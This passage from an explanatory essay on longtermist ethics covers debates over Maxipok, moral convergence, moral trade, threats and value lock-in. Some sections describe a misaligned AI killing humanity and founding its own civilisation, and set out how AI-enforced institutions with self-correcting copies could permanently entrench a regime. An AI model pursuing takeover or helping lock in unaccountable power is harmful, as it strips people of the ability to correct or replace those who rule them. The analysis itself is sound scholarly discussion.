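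This is a fair point about free adults with access to advanced technology, but it doesn't apply to beings who have no way out. Farmed animals have none today, and the owners of artificial minds might not give those minds one. The point also can't save the view that value has an upper limit but no lower limit, because nobody can be confident enough about how future societies will behave to put the risk below one in 10²². It is stronger if goodness has no upper limit. The best futures may then be about as good as the worst are bad, and survival is worthwhile if the good ones are sufficiently more likely.

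How much more likely depends on the weight we give to suffering. In a note to *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good ones, after allowing for moral uncertainty. At ten times, a civilisation that devoted a tenth as many resources to producing suffering as to producing happiness would be no better than extinction. He expects people to create bad things much less often than they miss chances to create good ones, so he suspects that improving good futures usually matters more than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

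Another forum critic thought the product model wrongly left out negative futures. Its factors all lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible result is close to zero. The critic found net-negative futures easy to imagine, for instance if humanity spread suffering wildlife through space, and warned that giving humanity more power could then do harm. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. A better version would estimate the good and the bad separately, then subtract the bad from the good. The model can still show how one mistake might waste most of a good future, but it can't support the assumption that F is positive.

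### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain whether value has an upper or lower limit. *No Easy Eutopia* considers someone who gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism, with these scores.

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
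| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest approach is to average across each row, which gives the common-sense utopia a score of about 0.53. This person has to choose between two plans. A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The cautious plan averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Almost all of the difference comes from the third view's figure of −10,000. Without that view, the ambitious plan would score higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.41.

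Averaging like this assumes that all three views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is a mistake. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight they gave the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been, just because humanity turned out to be able to do more.

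They prefer two other methods. The first scales each view so that its scores vary by the same amount overall, which leaves the two plans almost level, with the cautious one slightly ahead. The second compares the views in pairs, starting from the outcomes on which both views seem to agree, and puts the ambitious plan far ahead. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the view without a ceiling than on the other two, so that view has the most influence on the choice when every option is better than extinction. Even someone who thinks value probably has a ceiling may therefore have to treat a near-best future as a narrow target.

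## Whether surviving societies would converge on a near-best future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that few surviving futures would come close to the best if nobody made a serious effort to get there. Their sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), asks how likely people are to make that effort and succeed. It points out that an outcome that would rarely happen by accident may be easy to achieve on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, wings evolved more than once because natural selection favoured animals that could fly.

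If nearly every surviving society would reach a near-best future, Dichotomy would be true even if very few possible futures were near-best. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this a wide basin of attraction, and they interpret Bostrom's remark that good civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track" in this way. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 per cent. They compare it to an object passing a planet, which either escapes or falls in.

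This kind of convergence requires most people with power to find out what makes a future good, to care about it and to be able to act on it. Caring about particular good things is not enough. Suppose Alice helps the poor and would carry on even if she learned that something else did more good. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de re*. She would want to do good *de dicto* if she wanted to do whatever is best, and would change her plans on learning that she had been wrong about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, people need the *de dicto* motive, because without it they would reach such a future only by coincidence.

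### Agreement and progress so far

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support better medicine. They may disagree once technology can produce exactly the kind of life each favours. The first might want people to live in constant bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

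Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now could end up very far apart after much more of it. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then put people ten times as far apart on average. However, the model includes no pull towards the truth, and whether such a pull exists is the point in dispute.

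Much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted democracy and women's rights, but this may be weak evidence that societies converge on the best values, because people who grew up with modern values will naturally see a movement towards those values as progress. A total utilitarian could also point to losses. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, there would now be more than a billion Americans, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

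Past moral progress also depended heavily on wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist. Designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, whether or not that servitude is wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) posted a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, and a reader, OscarD, suggested another way progress might continue. In OscarD's view, most people follow the morals of polite society, but a few really want to know what is right, and over many generations they could gradually change the views of the rest. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones. OscarD thought the few would still help if an idea's truth had no bearing on its popularity, and would fail only if true ideas tended to be less popular.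 This seems right, provided that the few can find the truth and that nobody makes irreversible decisions first.

### What very rich people would pay for

The best argument for convergence doesn't need people to become much more virtuous. It assumes that each person's preferences fit the formula

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar of x adds less than the one before, because there are only so many meals and houses a person can enjoy. Each extra dollar of y adds about as much as the last, because there is always someone else to help. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

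For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y/1,000,000, with both amounts in dollars a year. An extra dollar spent on oneself adds 1/x, and an extra dollar of moral spending adds one millionth. This person keeps every dollar up to an income of $1 million and gives away everything above that. Someone who cares a thousandth as much about morality starts giving only above $1 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who decide society's direction after advanced AI to be millions or billions of times richer than people today. The last two rows of the table apply those multiples to an income of $50,000.

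| Yearly income | Share for moral aims | Share if moral concern is a thousandth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 million | 50% | 0 |
| $50 billion | 99.998% | 98% |
| $50 trillion | almost 100% | 99.998% |

So even a very faint wish to do good could determine how nearly all of the world's resources are used. The only exceptions would be people with essentially no such wish, and they may be rare.

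Some selfish desires may not level off either. A person might want to live as long as possible, have ever more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies. Suppose the person in the first column also values collecting galaxies, and each dollar spent on this adds 1/900,000. They will then spend $900,000 on ordinary comforts, everything else on galaxies, and nothing on moral aims. The argument shows that people will spend almost everything on their strongest open-ended desire, but it gives no reason to expect that desire to be a moral one.

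Competition for status can have the same effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will stop caring about extra money once they are. But if many people want this, each has to keep ahead of the others, and no amount of money will satisfy them all.

Billionaires' giving is some evidence of how much very rich people would give. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and their giving at about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This share understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of the income, and gifts may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend or give away. Their giving is also weak evidence about people a million times richer than today's average, because someone with the weaker moral concern in the table would give nothing on a billionaire's typical income and nearly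 everything on a far larger one.

Even spending with a moral aim may be misguided. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people using their vast wealth to build endless temples to a favoured god. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, sincere people with a slightly mistaken moral theory could lose most of the possible value.

A related argument is that altruists will come to own more of the world because they are more willing to save for the distant future. Suppose they begin with a thousandth of all wealth, and their wealth grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. They will own about 95 per cent after 1,000 years, but still less than 0.3 per cent after a century, so their wealth may grow too late if people settle the big questions early. Patient people might also be saving for something selfish or mistaken.

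People who want good lives for themselves might create a very good world even if nobody aims at the good. Adam Smith similarly observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. But self-interested people would have little reason to create additional happy people, and might create unhappy ones as servants. The best experiences may also be possible only for minds so different from ours that none of us could have them and still be the same person.

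### The immortal dictator

MacAskill and Assadi object to the wide basin with the case of an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. No rival can force the dictator to adopt any particular kind of society, so the future depends mainly on what the dictator wants, and it might be close to ideal, close to worthless or anywhere between. After reading drafts of Forethought's essay, however, a surprising number of people thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future, by working out what is valuable and then wanting to pursue it.

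The dictator could learn what is good and not care. If learning it would make them care, they could refuse to learn it, for instance by avoiding certain arguments. They could also irrevocably commit their resources to some other purpose before listening to anyone.

People without absolute power may feel the same reluctance. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You might well buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to barely change their views, or find the person they would become unpleasantly alien.

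This limits what superintelligent advisers could achieve. They might simulate each person's reflection billions of times, with each simulation covering millions of years, and remove every factual error. But a politician usually picks advisers with a similar outlook and asks them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Even someone willing to listen might find the conclusions impossible to understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

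The dictator case refutes the claim that convergence is inevitable. It is weaker against the claim that convergence is likely, since a defender can say that absolute and permanent rule by one person is improbable. But a whole society could also refuse to listen, or listen and not care, without anyone holding absolute power.

### Whether a moral truth would be enough

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, intelligent people have something to converge on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this makes convergence more likely. But they expect that most people would find a moral truth that doesn't depend on human wishes very strange, so people might believe it without wanting to act on it.

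Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief always brings some motivation to act on it. If it doesn't, everyone might accept the correct moral theory and largely ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If it does, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning what morality requires, which may be why they dislike being lectured about charity. Either way, the existence of a moral truth doesn't ensure that anyone will use the resources in space to promote it.

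If there is no objective moral truth, morality may depend on what each person would want after ideal reflection. People would then be more willing to act on their moral views, but less likely to agree. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, each would think the other's ideal world wasted most of its resources. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how much they were willing to change.

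Some commenters replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, especially people who are like them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that they and a classmate will be best friends forever.

A popular middle position is that humans would converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than it sounds, because what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one tiny target. If anything could do that, it would be something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this should affect other kinds of mind too. They therefore think that either broad convergence across many kinds of mind or almost no convergence is more likely.

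If there were almost no convergence, the obvious way to get a future you value would be to gain power yourself. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you held all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that fraction to a millionth.

Now suppose instead that there is broad convergence, and that a surviving future is worth 0.1 of the best. Adding a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of survival would gain just as much, since

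0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that, so they recommend acting mainly on the assumption of broad convergence. This gives Maxipok some support, since survival is worth more if people would later converge. The support would be much stronger if a surviving future with convergence were worth 0.9 than if it were worth 0.1.

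### Trade between people who disagree

The world might reach a near-best future even if most people don't care about the good. The most promising route in *Convergence and Compromise* is for a minority to find the correct view and bargain with everyone else. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, which is about 8,000 people today. Such bargains are a form of what Toby Ord calls *moral trade*. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops littering, and both will think the world is better for it.

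The gains from trade could be very large when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose total utilitarians control 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and people with common-sense moral views control the rest. Without trade, the future scores at most about 0.01 by utilitarian standards. But the other group might want little more than a flourishing Milky Way. It could trade its claims to the remaining galaxies for things it values closer to home, and the future could then be close to the best possible on both views.

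Groups can also trade because they differ in patience or in their attitude to risk, or because the same resources can serve both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that has both. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests another compromise, between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope for radically different successors. Superintelligent AI could help by finding deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

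Trade helps much less when both sides have open-ended aims that they cannot pursue with the same resources. If Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, resources used for one god's temple cannot be used for the other's. Either would find it easier to strike a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. But if great wealth leaves people with mainly open-ended desires, as the quasilinear argument suggests, there will be fewer people like Claudia to trade with.

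In that case, the value of the future depends largely on how much people with the correct view own at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with open-ended aims as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of those with open-ended aims. Even if they all held the correct view, they might have only about 1 per cent of the resources.

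Trade also requires that someone with the correct view has something to offer. Suppose one person in 100 holds it, and a 1 per cent share of power is enough to secure half of the possible value through trade. If power is evenly spread, the future scores 0.5 out of 1. If one randomly chosen person rules the world, the future has a 1 per cent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise perhaps scores 0, so the expected score is 0.01. OscarD made the general point that when the first small share of power achieves the most, concentrating power is bad even if the expected share held by people with good values stays the same. He added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

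Majorities could also forbid what a minority values most. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which may provide some of the best experiences money can buy.

### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. He loses the resources if he gives in, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the outcome is much worse in his view than if they had never met.

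A few threats of this kind could cancel out a great deal of good. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying them out, and the other 99 per cent on the best possible things. If good and bad count equally, the future still scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things count ten times as much, it scores 0.89. If they count a hundred times as much, it scores

0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01,

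which is slightly worse than extinction. The result is similar if terrible things are simply cheaper to make than wonderful ones.

Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats and more willing to give in to them. If so, they would gradually lose resources to people with worse values. A law against such threats is hard to write because it has to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining, and it is unclear whether all sides would accept one.

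Without threats, trade would probably achieve a near-best future on views that put a ceiling on value, because satisfying those views takes so few resources. It might still fail on views without a ceiling. With threats, the outlook is poor on most of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider. They conclude that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but they say they have not studied the subject closely.

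In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought a surviving future would achieve less than 1 per cent of the possible value on average. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments for convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after closer analysis, to between 5 and 10 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in their summary that partial convergence with trade puts the figure "comfortably above 1%", setting aside the risk of astronomical suffering. These are personal judgements that aren't based on a calculation. Still, they imply that surviving futures are on average far from the best, which is hard to reconcile with a wide basin of attraction.

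### Pooling information and reflecting deeply

When MacAskill and Assadi posted *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter argued that they had underrated the force of moral motives. People who want to do whatever is right will be unsure what that is. If they share what they know, their probabilities for different moral theories should move closer together, and so should the futures they try to create. Those futures would be similar even if the shared view were wrong.

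The commenter appealed to agreement theorems. Robert Aumann proved the best-known one in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, and each knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

The difficulty is that people may not share a starting point. Suppose one person initially gives a moral theory a 50 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 5 per cent. They then pool their evidence, which is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The first person should now be 80 per cent confident and the second only about 17 per cent. Enough further evidence would bring their estimates close together, but people who start from different intuitions may also disagree about what counts as evidence for a moral theory.

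The commenter accepted that the argument fails for people with *de re* motives. If you want to help cows and I want to help chickens, no amount of shared information will make us want the same thing. If people converged on a mistaken view, surviving futures might cluster far below the best. Maxipok could still be good advice in that case, but only if nobody could change which view people converged on.

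Another commenter, Jordan Arel, thought that almost everything depends on whether humanity goes through "deep reflection", a comprehensive process for deciding what to do with its future. Without it, the future would probably be worth little more than nothing, because many different mistakes could each destroy most of its value. If humanity does go through it, the share of resources that people use as the process recommends could achieve close to the best possible value. If the probability of deep reflection is r and that share is s, the expected value of a surviving future is roughly r × s of the best possible value. For example, it is 0.1 if r is 0.2 and s is 0.5.

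This restores part of Maxipok, because failing to reflect would be an existential catastrophe on this view. But raising the share s from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the future a fifth better without preventing any catastrophe. Arel also thought people might not agree to follow the conclusions, so a grand bargain might be necessary.

The idea is close to Cotton-Barratt's good reflective governance. Arel's 2025 draft, *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk*, distinguishes setting up a reflection process from locking in particular values, because the process leaves people free to work out which values they want. But Arel worries that humanity may not be patient enough to reflect before it makes lasting decisions.

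The 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could soon fit more than a thousand years of human reflection into a few years. Like *No Easy Eutopia*, it warns that we probably have moral blind spots, just as people who had settled space a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them. It says the case for reflection does not depend on moral realism, since someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still expect to make a more beautiful universe by planning it carefully. This is a good reason to reflect but a weaker reason to expect agreement, because two careful planners with different tastes would still make different universes.

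One reader replied that humanity might die out while still deliberating. The reader also thought that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, in ethics as much as in other fields. The reader therefore preferred that humanity reflect while expanding into space rather than delay expansion for long. Testing ideas along the way makes sense if people can undo their mistakes, but a settlement that has adopted the wrong values may not want to undo them.

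## Whether anything short of catastrophe has permanent effects

Someone can reject Dichotomy and still accept Maxipok. Suppose surviving futures differ enormously in value and societies will not converge. Maxipok could still be good advice if nothing we do now, apart from causing or preventing a catastrophe, has a lasting effect on which of those futures we get. Wars, new laws and even global dictatorships would matter for a while, but later events would override their effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism.

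### Two ways for an effect to wash out

Longtermists often call the same idea the washing-out hypothesis. It covers two problems that Thorstad separates, according to Riley Harris's *Summary: The scope of longtermism*. The first is that our actions may have no lasting effects, as when a country repeals a law and life goes back to how it was. The second is that they may have lasting effects that nobody can predict. Even a repealed law affects who is later born, but we have no idea whether this makes the distant future better or worse.

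Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models the problem of prediction. An altruist receives signals about how much good an action will do at each future time, and the signals get noisier further ahead. In a simple version, the altruist starts out expecting no effect, with a variance of 1, and the noise in the signal for year t has a variance of t². If the signals suggest a benefit of b every year, the altruist should expect a benefit in year t of only

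b / (1 + t²).

Over all future years this adds up to about 1.08b, so an action that seems to do good forever is worth little more than one year of its apparent benefit. If the variance of the noise grows only in proportion to t, however, the total has no limit. The model suits ordinary actions better than ones that push the world into a state it will rarely leave, because uncertainty may stop growing in such a state.

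MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have a framework that helps to show what a lasting improvement requires. They split the value of bringing about some state of affairs into three factors. *Significance* is how much value the state adds per year while it exists, and *persistence* is how long it lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed anyway. Suppose that a reform adds 2 units of value a year and lasts 1,000 years, but someone else would have introduced it a century later. Its contingency is 0.1, so introducing it now is worth

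2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200 units.

One example in *What We Owe the Future* is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo. They have been gone for about 12,000 years and may stay gone until the end of the universe, so their extinction is exceptionally persistent. Its contingency could still be low, if other hunters would soon have killed them anyway. A persistence sceptic thinks that every change short of catastrophe lacks either persistence or contingency over a long enough period.

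### How durable an improvement has to be

An improvement does not need to be certain to last. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives. One project cuts the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, which gains 0.01V. Another makes the whole surviving future 5 per cent better with probability q, and otherwise washes out, which gains about 0.05 × q × V. The two are equally good when

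q = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

If both projects cost the same, a 5 per cent improvement is therefore better as long as it has more than a one in five chance of lasting. A 1 per cent improvement would have to be practically certain to last.

The comparison is less favorable to improvements if they wash out at a steady rate. Suppose that each later century has a small probability x of extinction and a probability w that the improvement disappears. Humanity then lasts 1/x centuries on average and the improvement lasts 1/(x + w), so the ratio of the two, x/(x + w), replaces q. The improvement is the better option only if w is less than four times x. But an astronomically long future requires a tiny x, so even a slow rate of washing out is too fast. Defenders of smaller changes need to show that w can also fall almost to zero, as it would with lock-in.

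Extinction may also be less permanent than it looks. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of space if nobody from Earth did. If both figures are 50 per cent, our region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would on average be as good as our descendants, preventing extinction is a quarter as valuable as it seemed, and the required value of q drops from 0.2 to 0.05.

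This probably overstates how easily humanity would be replaced, because the most likely causes of human extinction would also threaten other life on Earth. But a persistence sceptic cannot easily object that the replacements would be worse, because that would require predicting the quality of the distant future, which the sceptic says we cannot do.

### Why washing out supports only survival

Even if persistence scepticism were true, it would not justify Maxipok, because existential catastrophes include more than extinction. A totalitarian world government is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and the sceptic expects all such governments to fall eventually. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the sceptic should accept a narrower rule, which they call Max-PS: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

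Max-PS gives little support to work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, although Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* lists alignment as the highest priority. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation, which would have originated with humans. Under a literal reading of Max-PS, nothing would have been lost, even if the machines had no conscious experience, so alignment would matter only insofar as the AI might also die out.

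A sceptic may say that an AI's civilisation would be much worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most readers will agree, but he sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether the future would be better with the United States or China as the dominant power. In both cases, an event this century would affect how good civilisation is for a very long time. Futures under different human rulers may resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a future under AI. That would make an AI takeover a larger change than a shift of power between countries, but the shift could still have lasting effects.

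### Institutions that enforce themselves

History seems to support the sceptic. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill answers that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles into one slot. Whether upheaval continues depends on its causes. Rulers die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and depend on soldiers who may desert them. New inventions upset the balance of power, and other countries invade. MacAskill thinks several of these causes may soon disappear.

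Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, counted lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report backed it up. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, covers the subject in much more detail. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In their scenario, an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as a world government, could make itself permanent roughly as follows.

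1. The founders train AI systems to understand and pursue their aims. Unlike a written constitution, such a system could give a judgement on cases that the founders never considered.
2. They put these systems in charge of the army, the police and other essential work, so that the institution no longer depends on people who might rebel.
3. They store copies in many places and repair any damaged copy by comparing it with the rest. If there are five copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a particular error before the next check, most of them will be wrong only about once in 100,000 checks.
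4. When a hard case comes up, or a system seems to have changed, they restart an original copy and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

A local disaster would not destroy every copy, and AI systems could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive a global disaster that blocked out the sun. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and they say much less about whether anyone would want to make an institution last that long. They also assume that people will have solved the alignment problem first.

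MacAskill describes other routes to permanent effects, some of which don't require a world government. Two countries could let AI systems enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. A dictator could copy his own mind and fill the army and the cabinet with the copies. Governments could design new minds to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance. People might also alter their own minds, for example so that no evidence could change a religious belief.

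Longer lives alone would probably not extend dictatorships by much. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so the case for lock-in depends mainly on loyal AI systems.

### Star systems that nobody can conquer

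Settling space might make a division of resources permanent even if nobody ruled everything. Scholars of international relations call a situation *defence-dominant* when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them.

Star systems might stay defence-dominant permanently. An attacker would have to move forces across many light-years, and the defender could probably see them coming. The attacker's information about targets would be years out of date, so the defender could protect them by moving them around. The defender could also surround the system with dust, since hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light would cause a powerful explosion. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be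 defence-dominant, though he isn't confident.

Whoever claimed the most star systems at the start, or could pay the most for them at an auction, might then keep them forever. This could happen surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

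*Beyond Existential Risk* also says that each group's values and system of government would be locked in along with its territory. An owner whom nobody can conquer might still change their mind, so this does not follow. MacAskill says in a note to his own essay that defence-dominance would not by itself amount to lock-in, because ideas can spread without any change in ownership. To lock in values too, the owners would need something like the self-enforcing institutions described above.

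### How short-lived power could become permanent

A regime would not need all this technology from the start. It could hold power for ten years, use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

The regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether it becomes more secure over time. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first decade. If the odds are the same in every later decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 38,000. If it instead has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, but each period is twice as long as the last, it must survive 27 periods to last a billion years, and has about a 6 per cent chance of doing so. If the risk also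 halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

In general, a regime can last forever only if its yearly risk of losing power falls faster than 1/t, where t is the time since the regime began. If its periods double in length without becoming any safer, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the regime will eventually lose power, though perhaps not for a very long time.

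This brings the important decisions closer to the present. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who would ordinarily have lasted a few decades but is still in power when AGI arrives. Whether today's most powerful countries remain democracies could then affect the whole future.

### How likely any of this is

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI taking control. If the future were equally likely to score 0 or 1, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could typically put the chance of a 1 at about 79 or 21 per cent, instead of 50. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

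These are personal judgements, and they depend heavily on AI. In August 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. In a LessWrong post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He expects this period of extremely rapid AI progress, driven by AI itself, to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the others, with good reason to secure its position against new weapons and ideologies. Rulers have often tried to do this by much cruder means. In the thirteenth century, for instance, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people.

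However, q measures the chance that a particular improvement becomes permanent, which can be low even if something is very likely to become permanent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of lock-in this century, a 50 per cent chance that today's reform is still in place when it happens, and a 50 per cent chance that the people in charge then decide to keep it. This gives a q of 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent that a 5 per cent improvement needed. Someone who influences the lock-in itself might do better, but would also have to know which outcome to aim for.

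### What might break a lock-in

An AI system has to keep learning to govern, and what it learns may change its aims. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's might be too. The AI's concepts could also shift. If a constitution protects "human beings" and people later copy their minds onto computers, the AI would have to decide whether the copies count as human beings, and its answer might depend on which arguments it heard first.

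Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest putting the question to many fresh copies of the original system, presenting the arguments to each in a different order, and letting them confer. A cautious institution could also ban any research that might unsettle its values, or stop all technological and philosophical progress. But if it did this too early, it would never leave Earth and would end when the planet became uninhabitable. They also accept that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving much the same way. In that case, a wide variety of values could survive only among institutions that refused to do more.

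Permanence is therefore most plausible in rigid, stagnant regimes. This weakens the argument against Maxipok, because many of those regimes would count as existential catastrophes, which anyone following the rule already has reason to prevent. It is harder to argue that a merely good society could lock in being somewhat better while remaining open enough to keep learning.

An institution could also fail by chance. If its risk of failure is one in a million each year, it will last about a million years on average, which is only a thousandth of a billion years. Comparing copies removes random errors, but identical copies may share a design flaw or all be persuaded by the same bad argument. The three authors propose extensive testing in simulations, with supervision by copies that have seen less of the outside world. They admit they can't rule out every source of drift. An alien civilisation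 could also be stronger than the institution.

A reader of MacAskill's LessWrong post thought that designing new minds and editing existing ones would make societies less stable. This seems plausible where people are free to experiment, but much less plausible where one authority controls what they may change.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world, or competition among many groups might gradually favour whichever values spread best. This difference matters here because competition could produce a result that is permanent (high persistence) but hardly depends on anything we do (low contingency). Such a result would give nobody a reason to work on smaller improvements.

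Historical evidence cannot settle much of this question. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have shaped the distant future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on its liberal ideas. So far, their influence has lasted about 250 years, which is one four-millionth of a billion years. Historical studies of persistence typically cover centuries and cannot test a mechanism that relies on technology nobody has built yet, so the case for lock-in has to rest on the engineering arguments.

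### If extinction washes out too

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, thinks that even generous assumptions leave almost nothing after a billion years. He grants a 1 per cent chance that humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values within 10,000 years. He then assumes that only 1 per cent of the remaining chance of success is lost every million years. Over a thousand such periods, that leaves

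0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

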